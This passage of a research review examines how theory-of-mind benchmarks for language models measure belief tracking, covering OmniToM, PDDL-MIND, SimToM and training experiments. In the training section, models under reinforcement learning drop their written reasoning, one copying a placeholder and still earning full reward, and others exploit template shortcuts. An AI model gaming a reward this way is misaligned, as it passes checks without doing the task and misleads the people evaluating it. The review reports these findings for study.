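| Llama-3.1 8B | 37.21% | 60.79% |

Gemma-3 27B came second on extraction and last on final answers. Bawatneh and colleagues take the different rankings as a sign that the two tests capture different things, but most of the disagreement comes from Gemma. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.40 with Gemma and 0.81 without it (1 would mean identical rankings). Gemma also answered fewer questions correctly than two models with less than a third of its parameters, which is odd. On false-belief stories, it had the best extraction score of all nine models but got only 60% of the final answers right, against 90% for Mistral-Small. A problem with how Gemma gave its answers could produce this pattern, and is worth ruling out before concluding that the model tracks beliefs well but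 can't use them.

Individual cases are better evidence that a model can answer correctly even when its record of the characters' beliefs is wrong. In one story, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei find a shirt in a box on a terrace. Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama-3.3 70B answered all six questions correctly, including where Xiao Gang thinks Zhang Wei will look (the box). But its list of Xiao Gang's beliefs includes "Zhang Wei knows Xiao Gang moves the shirt to the drawer". If Xiao Gang believed that, he would expect Zhang Wei to look in the drawer.

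Gemini 2.5 Pro made a different kind of mistake. In one story, a man called Bohan meets his friend's enormous dog and tells her that she has an elephant. The model correctly answered that he was joking, but it listed Bohan as believing that his friend has an elephant and no dog.

The models wrote their lists and answered the questions separately, so a wrong list doesn't show that a model reached its answer by luck, and a right one wouldn't show that it had used those beliefs. Checking the reasoning that a model writes before an answer raises a similar problem. Llama-3.3 70B may have worked out the answer about the shirt properly but made a mistake in its list of 21 statements. Even so, the list and the answer can't both be right, and the six questions alone wouldn't have revealed the error.

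### Who checks the reference?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 895 reference lists. Bawatneh and colleagues chose this model using lists that people had written for 21 stories. They spent about 1,100 hours of human work on developing the method, but didn't have people audit the finished benchmark.

On the 21 stories, Claude's lists scored an F1 of 72.88% against the human ones. F1 is the same whichever list is used as the reference, so a human list would score about 73% against Claude's. If the other stories are similar, 73% is roughly what a competent person would get, and the best model's 61.63% is closer to human level than it looks. Claude's labels were more reliable, matching the human ones 94.42% of the time.

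Even the paper's worked examples contain debatable entries. In one, Mingfeng winks at Xiaolin while their friend Xiaoyu is playing with her dog. The reference includes Xiaoyu seeing the wink, but this isn't stated in the story. A model careful enough to leave it out would lose a point.

The researchers tested how much the scores depended on which models wrote the reference and judged the answers. When Mistral-Large wrote the reference instead of Claude, scores rose by 2–7 points and Gemma-3 27B overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Llama-3.3 70B replaced GPT-5 as the judge, scores rose by 14–19 points. GPT-5 is the better judge, since it agreed with people on 88% of matches, compared with 76% for Llama. But GPT-5 is also somewhat generous, giving an average F1 of 64.5% on a set of lists to which human judges gave 58.2%.

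The broad order of the models stayed similar through these changes, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. Small differences in rank still shouldn't count for much. In the results Bawatneh and colleagues posted on the project's website before they added Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-3 27B ranked first with 57.69%.

### Is writing a belief list a skill of its own?

A person can understand the shirt story perfectly and still not know that a good answer should include "Zhang Wei believes there is a drawer on the terrace". Knowing what to list depends partly on knowing the format, and there is good evidence that this affects the scores.

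While developing OmniToM, Bawatneh and colleagues tried four levels of instruction on the 21 human-annotated stories. Level 1 was the least detailed. Level 3, which they used for the main results, breaks the task into steps. Level 4 adds rules for a good list, advice for each type of story and two worked examples. These are the extraction scores:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
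|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 36% | 37% | 45% | 68% |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 38% | 44% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 29% | 54% | 52% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32% | 46% | 49% | 68% |

With two examples and some advice, every model roughly doubled its score on the same stories. Some of the gain comes from help with the reasoning, because the advice for false-belief stories is to look for an uninformed character's outdated belief. But the examples and advice are unlikely to have doubled the models' understanding of the stories, so much of the gain is probably due to format. With Level 4 instructions and human references, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64%, the lowest of the seven models compared, although it leads the main results.

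The number of statements a model writes also affects its score. Mistral-Large wrote about 10 per story, while the reference has 25. About 86% of its statements matched the reference, the highest share of any model, yet it came fifth. A model that lists ten beliefs, each matching a different belief in a reference of 25, would have 100% precision but 40% recall, giving an F1 of only 57%. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 27 statements per story and scored slightly higher than Mistral-Large, although just over half of its statements matched.

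Bawatneh and colleagues acknowledge that length affects the balance between precision and recall, but say that it doesn't by itself explain why models do worse on characters' beliefs than on facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 78% on facts and 53% on first-order beliefs. Length could still explain part of that gap, because the reference often repeats an obvious fact as a separate belief of each character who knows it. A model that leaves out these repetitions will miss many first-order beliefs while getting the facts right.

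The low extraction scores therefore don't show that models fail to track 40% of what characters believe. The contradictions within a list, such as the one about the shirt, are harder to explain by format. A test could count these contradictions separately and include questions about specific beliefs ("Does Xiao Gang think Zhang Wei knows about the move?") so that a model wouldn't have to guess which beliefs to include.

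### Belief records from real conversations

Short stories leave out most of what makes real people hard to follow. People interrupt themselves and rarely say everything they know. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, uses recordings of pairs working together. One person, the searcher, walked through a building looking for coloured boxes, while the other, the director, gave instructions over an audio link using an incomplete map. The study covers six conversations totalling 1,142 utterances.

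Three models read the transcripts and updated a record of each person's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance. This task is closer to filling in a whole table of beliefs than OmniToM is. Two people made the same kind of record from the transcripts alone. The annotators who made the reference record also had video from the searcher's head-mounted camera.

A language model then compared each record with the reference and counted four kinds of discrepancy. These are the totals over the six conversations:

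| Discrepancy | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 8.5B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two partners have opposing beliefs | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| A belief or goal is missing | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| A belief or goal has no support | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| A belief is wrong in some other way | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **1,238** | **3,396** | **1,265** | **1,577** |

Some discrepancies were unavoidable. If the searcher walks into another room without mentioning it, this appears in the video but not the transcript. The human record gives an idea of how much anyone could infer from the words alone.

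o3-mini and Gemma had lower discrepancy totals than people, but each model judged its own record, so a low total may only mean that the judge overlooked discrepancies. Gemma was marked as missing only one item in 1,142 utterances, which is hard to explain any other way unless it recorded nearly everything. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' reports by hand for one conversation. They found that 73–88% of the reported discrepancies in the models' records were real, compared with 52% in the human record, so the people probably made far fewer mistakes than the table lists. The check didn't cover discrepancies that the judges had missed.

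A more serious problem with the first row is that the study counts opposing beliefs as a discrepancy, even though the searcher and the director had different information and must sometimes have disagreed about where things were. A record that correctly captured such a disagreement could lose points, which is awkward for a test of theory of mind.

The fairest comparison is between Claude's record and the human one, because Claude judged both. It found 1,510 unsupported beliefs and goals in its own record and 233 in the human one. The real gap may be wider, because the researchers checked one conversation and found that nearly half of the discrepancies Claude reported in the human record were false alarms. People left things out about as often as o3-mini did, but they were much less likely than any of the models to write down unsupported beliefs and goals.

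## Which step fails when a model gets the answer wrong?

In one ToMi story, Benjamin and Isabella are in a workshop, where some pajamas are in a bottle. Isabella moves the pajamas to a drawer. Benjamin leaves, Isabella leaves, and Benjamin comes back. The question is where Benjamin thinks Isabella will look for the pajamas. He saw her move them, so the answer is the drawer. GPT-4 answered "bottle" and explained that Benjamin had left before the move. If he had, "bottle" would have been a sensible answer. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (Huang, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how a model can get the events wrong before it reasons about anyone's beliefs.

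Yi and colleagues distinguish three places where a model can fail:

- **Misreading events:** the model gets wrong who was present, what moved or who said what.
- **Losing track of the state:** it reads each event correctly but doesn't keep a consistent record as events add up.
- **Drawing the wrong conclusion about a belief:** it has the right record but still gets wrong what someone with partial information thinks or wants.

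To find which step fails, researchers can give the model the correct result of one step and see whether its score rises. If a model fails on the story alone but succeeds with a correct record of the state, it was probably failing when it made that record or at an earlier step. If it still fails, a later step is failing. This inference isn't certain, because a supplied result can also help by shortening the text or indicating what matters.

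### Three earlier aids

SymbolicToM, a program from Sclar and colleagues, does nearly all the belief tracking for the model that answers the question. It keeps a separate record for each chain of characters. Each record is a graph of people, objects and places, linked by relations such as "is in". After each sentence, other language models work out what has changed. The program then uses the graph of the real world to find everyone connected to the change, and treats them as witnesses.

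Suppose Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob moves it to a box. To answer "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?", the program picks the graph of what Bob thinks Alice thinks, retrieves the sentences the graph was built from, and asks the language model "Where is the celery?" With this help, GPT-3 averaged 92% on ToMi, a gain of 38 points. GPT-4's score rose from 58% to 100% on longer stories made of two false-belief episodes. But the program turns the belief question into a factual one before the model answers, so the gain can't show which of the earlier steps was the problem.

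SimToM, the method in *Think Twice*, leaves more to the model. The model first identifies which events a character knows about, then answers the question in a second prompt using only those events. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on false-belief questions.

| | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67% | 41% |
| Chain of thought | 34% | 56% |
| Two steps of reasoning, no filtering | 32% | 37% |
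| SimToM, model filters the story | 81% | 71% |
| SimToM, people filter the story | 96% | 96% |

The third row is a control, showing that the second prompt doesn't help by itself. The last row is the clearest example of supplying a step. When people removed what the character didn't know, GPT-3.5 answered almost every question correctly, so most of its mistakes came from deciding what to remove.

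Discrete World Models, Huang and colleagues' method, splits the story into parts, and after each part the model describes the state of the environment and what each character believes. The model gets no information beyond the story. GPT-4 answered the pajamas question correctly with this method. Among the five datasets tested, the method's best score was well above the best chain-of-thought score on FANToM (58% against 40%) but about the same on ToMi (63% for both). Since the model writes every description itself, a gain shows that it could do the steps when asked, but a wrong answer could come from an error in any of them.

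Huang and colleagues also propose a measure of how much there is to track. For a question about x, such as the apple's location or Bob's belief about it,

complexity = T(x) + τ · Σ T(y)

where T(x) is the number of times x changes, the sum covers everything else in the story, and τ is a discount that they set between 0.05 and 0.2. They labelled 50 problems from each dataset by hand. ToMi problems had on average 2.6 changes that mattered and 4.3 that didn't, while FANToM problems had 2.4 and 59.4. With τ = 0.1, that makes ToMi about 3 and FANToM about 8. So almost all of FANToM's extra complexity comes from things the model can ignore, if it knows to ignore them.

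### PDDL-MIND

Yi and colleagues wanted to measure the three failures separately. In their system, PDDL-MIND, a language model translates the story into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a notation for describing actions that a computer can check and execute.

The researchers first wrote a fixed set of rules, the domain file. It covers people, places, objects and things people say. It has a handful of actions, such as move, open, close, grab, drop and tell, and each physical action has preconditions and effects. To open a container, for example, a person must be in the same place as the container. The effect is that the container is open and the person has seen what is inside. The system then works in four steps:

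1. The model translates the opening scene into a starting state.
2. The model translates the rest of the story into a list of actions.
3. A program checks each action against the current state. If the preconditions hold, it applies the effects, and otherwise it ignores the action.
4. The model answers the question from the resulting record.

If s(i) is the state after action a(i), the third step is:

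- s(i) = the result of applying a(i) to s(i − 1), if the preconditions of a(i) hold in s(i − 1)
- s(i) = s(i − 1) otherwise

In one of the paper's examples, Karen is in the kitchen. The fridge contains two dish bowls and a bottle of wine, and the microwave contains a salmon, a condiment bottle and a bag of chips. Karen walks to the fridge, opens and closes it, then opens and closes the microwave. The question is whether she has more likely been trying to get a bag of chips or a remote control.

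| Action the model wrote | Did the program accept it? | What Karen has newly seen |
|---|---|---|
| Karen moves from the kitchen to the fridge | No | – |
| Karen opens the fridge | Yes | Two dish bowls, wine |
| Karen closes the fridge | Yes | – |
| Karen opens the microwave | Yes | Salmon, condiment bottle, chips |
| Karen closes the microwave | Yes | – |

The program presumably rejected the first action because the fridge is an object, not a place. The check worked as intended here, and the record is correct. The expected answer is the remote control, because Karen saw the chips and left them there. GPT-4o's output stated that she hadn't taken them, but its answer was still the chips.

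The model's mistake had a larger effect in another story, where David walks to a kitchen cabinet and opens it. The model had declared the cabinet a place, so the program accepted the move but rejected the opening. The record stopped there, before David had seen inside any cabinet, leaving GPT-4o with almost no evidence of what he wanted.

The program handles conversations similarly, by putting everyone present in an imaginary place, such as "conversation". When someone speaks, the program adds the utterance to the list of things each person there has heard. People who leave stop receiving utterances until they return.

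### The benchmarks and the scores

Yi and colleagues tested the system on FANToM and two newer benchmarks set in simulated homes. The first, *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), combines written descriptions with videos of one person looking for things. *Who Knows What* (2026), which uses both of the newer benchmarks, describes the MMToM-QA set as 134 videos and 600 two-option questions, half about beliefs and half about goals. The second, *MuMA-ToM* (2024), has several people who talk, help or get in each other's way, and some of the evidence appears only in the video and some only in the text. Its 900 questions, on 225 episodes, are divided equally among beliefs about objects, social goals, and beliefs about another person's goal.

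| | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o, model writes its own rules | 74.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o, parsed events without the check | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o, verified record | 88.3% | 88.8% | 78.5% or 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, chain of thought | 69.4% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verified record | 90.9% | 88.6% | 79.3% |
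| People | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

Yi and colleagues report two FANToM scores for GPT-4o with the verified record: 80.0% in the main results and 78.5% in the detailed comparison, which assigns 80.0% to another model, Kimi-K2-Instruct. They describe the 80.0% as an average over two types of question, on which GPT-4o scored 72.9% and 76.6%. Those scores can't average 80.0%, so 78.5% is probably the right figure.

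The human FANToM figure is the stricter "All" score. People averaged about 92% on the three main types of question, roughly 13 points above GPT-4o.

A smaller problem is that the chain-of-thought averages for MMToM-QA seem to give goal questions more weight than belief questions, while the averages for the verified record weight them equally. With equal weights, GPT-4o would score 64.4% with chain of thought instead of 61.4%. These problems don't change the overall result. The verified record removed about 70% of GPT-4o's errors on MMToM-QA, 80% on MuMA-ToM and 60% on FANToM.

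Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mostly because their parsing and state tracking are unreliable, and that the remaining problem with belief reasoning is small. To estimate its size, they inspected 40 of GPT-4o's remaining errors, 20 from each of the household benchmarks. In 13 of them, the record was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27, the model drew the wrong conclusion from a correct record, either about a belief or about what someone would have done otherwise (counterfactual reasoning). Since the system gets about 12% of questions wrong, reasoning failures would explain wrong answers on roughly 8% of all questions.

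That estimate is rough, since with 40 cases the true share of reasoning errors could easily be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. The sample also includes nothing from FANToM, where the system made the most errors. Yi and colleagues count Karen's case as a reasoning error, which is a bit harsh because, although she did leave the chips behind, few people would look for a remote control in a microwave.

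The results of sorting errors by hand also depend on how the categories are defined. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) counts both getting the timeline wrong and failing to account for a character's limited perspective as state tracking errors. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) groups wrong intermediate beliefs with mistakes about changes over time, and has a separate category for answers that follow the facts rather than what the character knows. The same wrong answer could therefore count as a state tracking failure in the first paper and a perspective-taking failure in the second.

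### Does the program already take the character's perspective?

PDDL-MIND has this problem too. Yi and colleagues describe the program as tracking state, but it also does much of the belief tracking. Its domain file includes "seen" and "heard", which the program fills in separately for each person.

In the FANToM conversation about Linda's dog, the program would add nothing to Kailey's list while she is out. To say whether Kailey knows the breed, the model can then check whether her list mentions it. A person reading the original conversation would have to notice that she had left, work out which remarks she missed, and conclude that she doesn't know, but the program has done most of this for the model.

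The household record also leaves things out. The prompt for the final question has slots for the person's actions, the record and the question, but no obvious slot for the description of the apartment. If the description is missing, the model is never told what is in the cupboards that Karen hasn't opened. PDDL-MIND would then resemble SimToM, since both withhold facts that could lead a model to answer from reality rather than from the person's beliefs.

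The scores for different types of question fit this reading fairly well:

| Question | GPT-4o, chain of thought | GPT-4o, verified record | Claude Sonnet 4.5, chain of thought | Claude Sonnet 4.5, verified record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, belief | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| MMToM-QA, goal | 43.5% | 85.7% | 51.5% | 89.0% |
| MuMA-ToM, belief | 57.8% | 88.7% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| FANToM, who has the information | 27.1% | 72.9% | 27.1% | 73.2% |
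| FANToM, who can answer | 25.9% | 76.6% | 26.0% | 73.8% |

On FANToM, the record greatly improved scores on questions about who knows something, which the "heard" lists are meant to track. Yi and colleagues don't report separate scores for questions about what a character believes. If the three question types count equally in the average, GPT-4o's score on belief questions rose only from about 83% to 86%.

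The models were already good at belief questions on MMToM-QA, so at least on this benchmark, the verified record can't have helped much by fixing mistakes about beliefs. Nearly all the gain was on goal questions. Knowing what a person saw and passed over helps a model infer their goal. A list of what Karen has seen provides that information, but a record of where everything is would not.

Most of the improvement came from steps before the program tracked any character's perspective, which weakens this criticism. The version without the check gives the model the parsed events but no verified states, so it apparently has no "seen" and "heard" lists either. GPT-4o still scored 75–80% with it. The lists can therefore explain at most the last gain in accuracy, which is 11 points on MMToM-QA, 9 on MuMA-ToM and about 4 on FANToM.

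But that first improvement is hard to read as evidence of a parsing failure, because GPT-4o did the parsing itself. If it couldn't read the events, its own translation of them wouldn't have raised its MuMA-ToM score by 38 points. It seems to have been able to extract the events as a separate step, but not to extract them and reason about them at the same time. The translation may also help by removing irrelevant text. Rules written from scratch worked only slightly worse than the researchers' rules, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the restructuring rather than from these particular rules.

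Discrete World Models had mixed results in the same experiments. GPT-4o's score fell from 61.4% to 36.0% on MMToM-QA but rose from 45.3% to 70.9% on FANToM. On the questions about who has the information, GPT-4o scored 78.5%, compared with 72.9% with the verified record. So on those questions it could keep the record at least as well as the program, provided that it did so after each part of the conversation.

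### From access to belief

Two findings from the last section seem to contradict Yi and colleagues. The models tested in OmniToM were poor at labelling who could know what, and Jung and colleagues found that models often failed false-belief questions even when given a correct list of who had perceived each sentence. If keeping track of information were the main problem, the list should have helped a lot.

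The list of who saw what did help once a program used it to delete what the character had missed. The same approach worked in a method called PercepToM, where the models made the lists themselves. On ToMi's false-belief questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 28% to 94% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 78% to 100%, while Llama-3 70B's fell from 80% to 74%. Most of the models therefore had more trouble using the information about who saw what than working it out.

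Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, found that deletion isn't necessary. In the same stories, they put "Liam does not know that" before each event Liam had missed. This substantially improved the tested models' false-belief scores without lowering their true-belief scores. A model given a list of perceivers has to notice that Liam's name is missing and infer that he doesn't know, whereas the added words state this directly. Stating what Anna recognised had a similar effect in Pi and colleagues' transparent-container test.

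Jeon and Lee then had models write out what a character does and doesn't know, without deleting any of the story. GPT-3.5 got 86% of BigToM's false-belief questions right this way, compared with 70% for SimToM, and 58% of FANToM's, compared with 27%. They think filtering does worse because the model has to produce its output in a strict format and sometimes removes an event that the character did see. If so, some of SimToM's errors come from copying out the wrong sentences rather than from failing to take the character's perspective.

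The graph, the filter, the "heard" list and the added phrase all attach the missing knowledge to a particular person, and the models then mostly answer correctly. Yi and colleagues call this state tracking, while Jung and colleagues treat much of it as part of going from perception to belief. Their results are compatible, and they disagree largely about what to call this intermediate step.

### Testing the steps separately

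A newer study comes closer to pulling that step apart. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, had models read the full history of two agents moving around a simulated house, looking for things and sending messages. Separate requests then tested four steps:

- **World:** where is everything?
- **Access:** what has each agent seen or heard about where things are?
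- **Belief:** where does each agent now think everything is, if they have any idea?
- **Decision:** where would this agent go to fetch this object?

Because the requests were independent, a mistake on one couldn't carry over to the next. In two further conditions, the researchers supplied the correct access or the correct beliefs. These are the results for five of the six models:

| Model | World | Access | Belief | Belief, given access | Decision | Decision, given beliefs |
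|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.1% | 33.8% | 49.3% | 60.2% | 66.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3% | 42.3% | 62.8% | 91.4% | 82.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 92.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0% | 86.5% | 94.7% | 99.6% | 83.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 100% |

These models made few errors about the state of the world, and Claude Opus 5.5 made almost none. Yet it got 29% of the entries about beliefs wrong. This is strong evidence that losing track of where things are is not the only reason models fail.

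Of Claude's 821 wrong entries, 598 involved an agent who didn't know where the object was. Another 89 involved an agent whose belief was out of date, and in the remaining 134 the agent's belief was correct. Presumably Claude often credited an agent with knowing a location that only the reader knew. Small models were much worse with outdated beliefs, and Qwen3.5-4B got only 22 of 247 right.

Supplying access helped every model and nearly solved the problem for the larger ones. Jung and colleagues' result seems to be the opposite, which may be because they supplied access in a different form. Yin and colleagues gave the model the locations that each agent had seen or heard about, organised by agent, while Jung and colleagues gave it a list of names for each sentence, which it had to reorganise. The newer models may also be better at this. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, still got 40% of the belief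 entries wrong when it had the right evidence, so that model does fail at the step from access to belief.

The access scores probably understate the models' ability. The answer key includes every location an agent has ever seen or heard about, even those that later turned out to be wrong, so a model that lists only the agent's current belief would lose points. That may be why GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher on beliefs than on the access those beliefs depend on.

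The perfect scores in the last column mean less than they seem to, because the model only had to look up the agent's belief about one object. The calendar task, in which five people arrange meetings, was harder. Each person has to propose the cheapest schedule that fits what they know, and some of them haven't heard about a change to someone's calendar. On 91 stories, Yin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 got all 455 people's beliefs right but only 309 of their schedules. The same model had struggled with beliefs in the house task, but here its mistakes were all in planning. So the step at which a model fails depends on what the task makes difficult.

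This also limits what anyone can conclude from MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and FANToM. Yi and colleagues have good reason to say that a few fixed rules and a reliable record are enough to answer most of the questions. These benchmarks therefore require little reasoning about minds beyond keeping track of who has seen and heard what. That doesn't mean they test only the ability to track the state of the world, since the Sally–Anne task mostly requires a child to keep track of what Sally missed.

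One more version of PDDL-MIND would largely settle which step fails. The program could give the model a verified record of where everyone and everything is after each action, keeping the full description of the scene but omitting the "seen" and "heard" lists. If GPT-4o still scored close to 88% on the household benchmarks, its main problem would be tracking the world. If its score fell back to about 78%, the useful part of the record would be the information about who knows what.

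## Does written reasoning show that a model is tracking beliefs?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text can read like a belief table in prose. In one ToMi story, Emily and Ava are in a dining room with a pumpkin in a basket. Ava leaves and goes to the study, and then Emily moves the pumpkin to a bottle. The question is where Emily thinks Ava will search for it. Lu and colleagues give the responses of three models, summarised here:

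| Model | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ava wasn't there for the move, so Emily assumes Ava still believes the pumpkin is in the basket | Basket |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after extra training | The pumpkin was in the basket, and the story doesn't mention another location | Basket |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after extra training | Emily moved the pumpkin before Ava went into the study, and last saw it in the bottle | Bottle |

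The 3B model is wrong about the story, which does mention the bottle, but its answer is correct. Most tests that use chain of thought score only the answer, so they would give this response the same mark as DeepSeek-V3's. The 7B model's text is useful because it shows that the model went wrong by putting two events in the wrong order.

### Training that ignores the reasoning

Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether the tests require this kind of reasoning. They trained five small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One of the two 7-billion-parameter models was a version for long texts. The training set had 2,000 questions from Hi-ToM's generator and 1,200 from ExploreToM. The Hi-ToM questions went up to third-order beliefs, and the researchers kept 600 new fourth-order questions for testing.

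They trained each model in two separate ways. In reinforcement learning, a model writes 16 responses to each question, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward had two parts:

- **Format:** +1 if the reasoning and the answer are each between the required markers, and −1 otherwise.
- **Answer:** +2 if the format is right and the answer is correct, and −2 otherwise.

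A correct answer in the right format therefore scores 3 points, a wrong answer in the right format scores −1, and any response in the wrong format scores −3. The content of the reasoning between the markers doesn't affect the score.

In supervised training, the model simply learned to produce the correct answer, with no reasoning to imitate. These are the scores on the fourth-order questions:

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training on answers |
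|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.83% | 85.83% | 88.17% |
| 1.5B | 25.17% | 89.33% | 86.17% |
| 3B | 27.50% | 88.17% | 92.67% |
| 7B | 28.83% | 82.83% | 94.00% |
| 7B, long-context | 17.83% | 94.50% | 93.67% |

GPT-4o scored 46.17% on the same questions, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 58.67%. A tiny model with half a billion parameters beat both by a wide margin without learning to write any reasoning. It still reached 80.33% when the researchers cut the training set to 800 questions.

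Under reinforcement learning, the smaller models mostly stopped reasoning in writing. The 1.5B model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. Lu and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. In the clearest case, the 0.5B model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions where its reasoning should have gone, then correctly answered a fourth-order question, which earns full marks under the reward scheme.

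The 7B models kept writing at about the same length. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the reasoning from 0 to 1 for its logic and its accuracy about the story. The long-context model's rating rose from 0.515 to 0.717. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was rated higher, at 0.826, but it answered far fewer questions correctly. So on this test, better reasoning didn't correspond to better answers across models.

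Lu and colleagues also gave the models' reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which scored 30.5% on the fourth-order questions by itself.

| Reasoning supplied to GPT-4o-mini | In full | Without the final conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| From the 3B model | 76.17% | 55.83% |
| From the long-context 7B model | 91.83% | 77.33% |

This is good evidence that the 7B model's text contains useful information about the story. But removing the conclusion doesn't always remove the answer. In one printed example, the question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks a tomato is. The 7B model writes three times that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope before giving the red envelope as its conclusion. GPT-4o-mini could have copied that location without following the rest.

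### What the training results leave open

These experiments show that a model can do very well on Hi-ToM and similar tests without writing down anyone's beliefs, so a high score is no evidence that a model reasons about beliefs in words. The model could still be tracking beliefs internally, since a neural network can do several steps of computation before it produces its first word. The experiments don't show whether the small models did this or learned a shortcut.

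The trained models had also seen thousands of examples generated by the same programs as the test questions, so they could learn the answer key's conventions, such as which characters believe which claims. A general-purpose model tested without examples usually hasn't had the chance to learn these conventions, so the results tell us more about possible flaws in the tests than about how the largest models solve them. Lu and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason at length, such as o3 or DeepSeek-R1.

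In a direct follow-up, Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found signs of a shortcut. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7B Qwen2.5 model on Hi-ToM questions of the first three orders. These are its scores with step-by-step reasoning:

| Order of the question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
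| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth (not in the training data) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

This model did better on questions with more layers of belief, and did best on a type it had not been trained on. If it were working through the layers one at a time, it should do worse as layers are added. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it was exploiting patterns in the templates, though they don't identify which ones.

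The structure of the stories allows one possible shortcut. In a one-chapter story, five people leave a room one after another. If we ignore what they say afterwards, the answer to a nested question is wherever the object was when the first of the people named in the question left. A fourth-order question names four of the five, so if the names are random, the first person to leave is among them 80% of the time. A model could therefore get most fourth-order questions right by always giving the object's location at the first departure. In first-order questions, the one person named is the first to leave only 20% of the time.

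The training also didn't carry over to other tests or question types. On OpenToM, a test with more natural stories, Sarangi and Salam's trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, depending on the training data, compared with 59.2% before training. Another version, trained on FANToM's two-option belief questions, rose from 27% to 91.5% on those questions but fell from 43% to 40.9% on FANToM's list questions. A model that had learned to keep a record of who knows what should have been able to use that record for both types of question.

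Lu and colleagues found some transfer. Their trained models also improved on ToMi, which wasn't in the training data, though its stories are much like Hi-ToM's.

### Comparing the reasoning with a correct record

If a final answer says little about the reasoning, the obvious alternative is to mark the reasoning itself. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, wrote a set of 1,088 questions for this purpose. For each story, they recorded what the main character should believe after every sentence. In one, Esther finds a bag that she can't see into:

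| Sentence | What Esther believes is in the bag |
|---|---|
| Esther finds a non-transparent paper bag | Unknown |
| The bag contains sweets and no vegetables | Unknown |
| The label says "vegetables" | Unknown |
| Esther doesn't open the bag | Unknown |
| She reads the label | Vegetables |

A model has to fill in the same kind of record before giving its answer. The record is correct if it matches the reference in order and ends with the same belief, though it may skip repeated entries. If a sentence is ambiguous, the reference allows more than one belief.

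Suppose a story says that a bag contains sweets, and a model immediately writes that Esther believes this. When she reads the label, the model changes her belief to vegetables. Its final answer is right, but its record of her beliefs counts as wrong because, for part of the story, it credited her with knowledge that only the reader had.

The dataset includes standard false-belief stories and ten kinds of perturbed ones, five of them based on Ullman's alterations. Nickel and colleagues tested six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3 70B. The table shows average accuracy on the false-belief questions for some of the perturbations.

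| Change to the story | Direct answer | Step-by-step record first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Irrelevant details | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| The container is transparent | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| The object changes by itself, as fruit ripens | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| The character has to infer the contents from what someone knows she likes | 37.6% | 25.5% |

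Writing the record helped a lot with the standard stories, but over the whole set it raised accuracy only from 49.9% to 53.8%. Nickel and colleagues suggest that it lowers accuracy when an early detail is crucial, because the later steps make that detail less prominent. This is possible, but each model saw only about 8 to 14 stories of each kind, so some of the differences may be noise.

The researchers then asked whether the models' answers depended on their reasoning. They measured how closely correct records and correct answers went together with the phi coefficient:

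φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of questions where the record and the answer are both right, b the number where only the record is right, c the number where only the answer is right, and d the number where both are wrong. Phi is 1 if the record and the answer are always right or wrong together, and 0 if whether one is right is unrelated to whether the other is. The six models scored between 0.31 and 0.58, and four passed the researchers' threshold of 0.4 for calling a model "faithful" to its reasoning.

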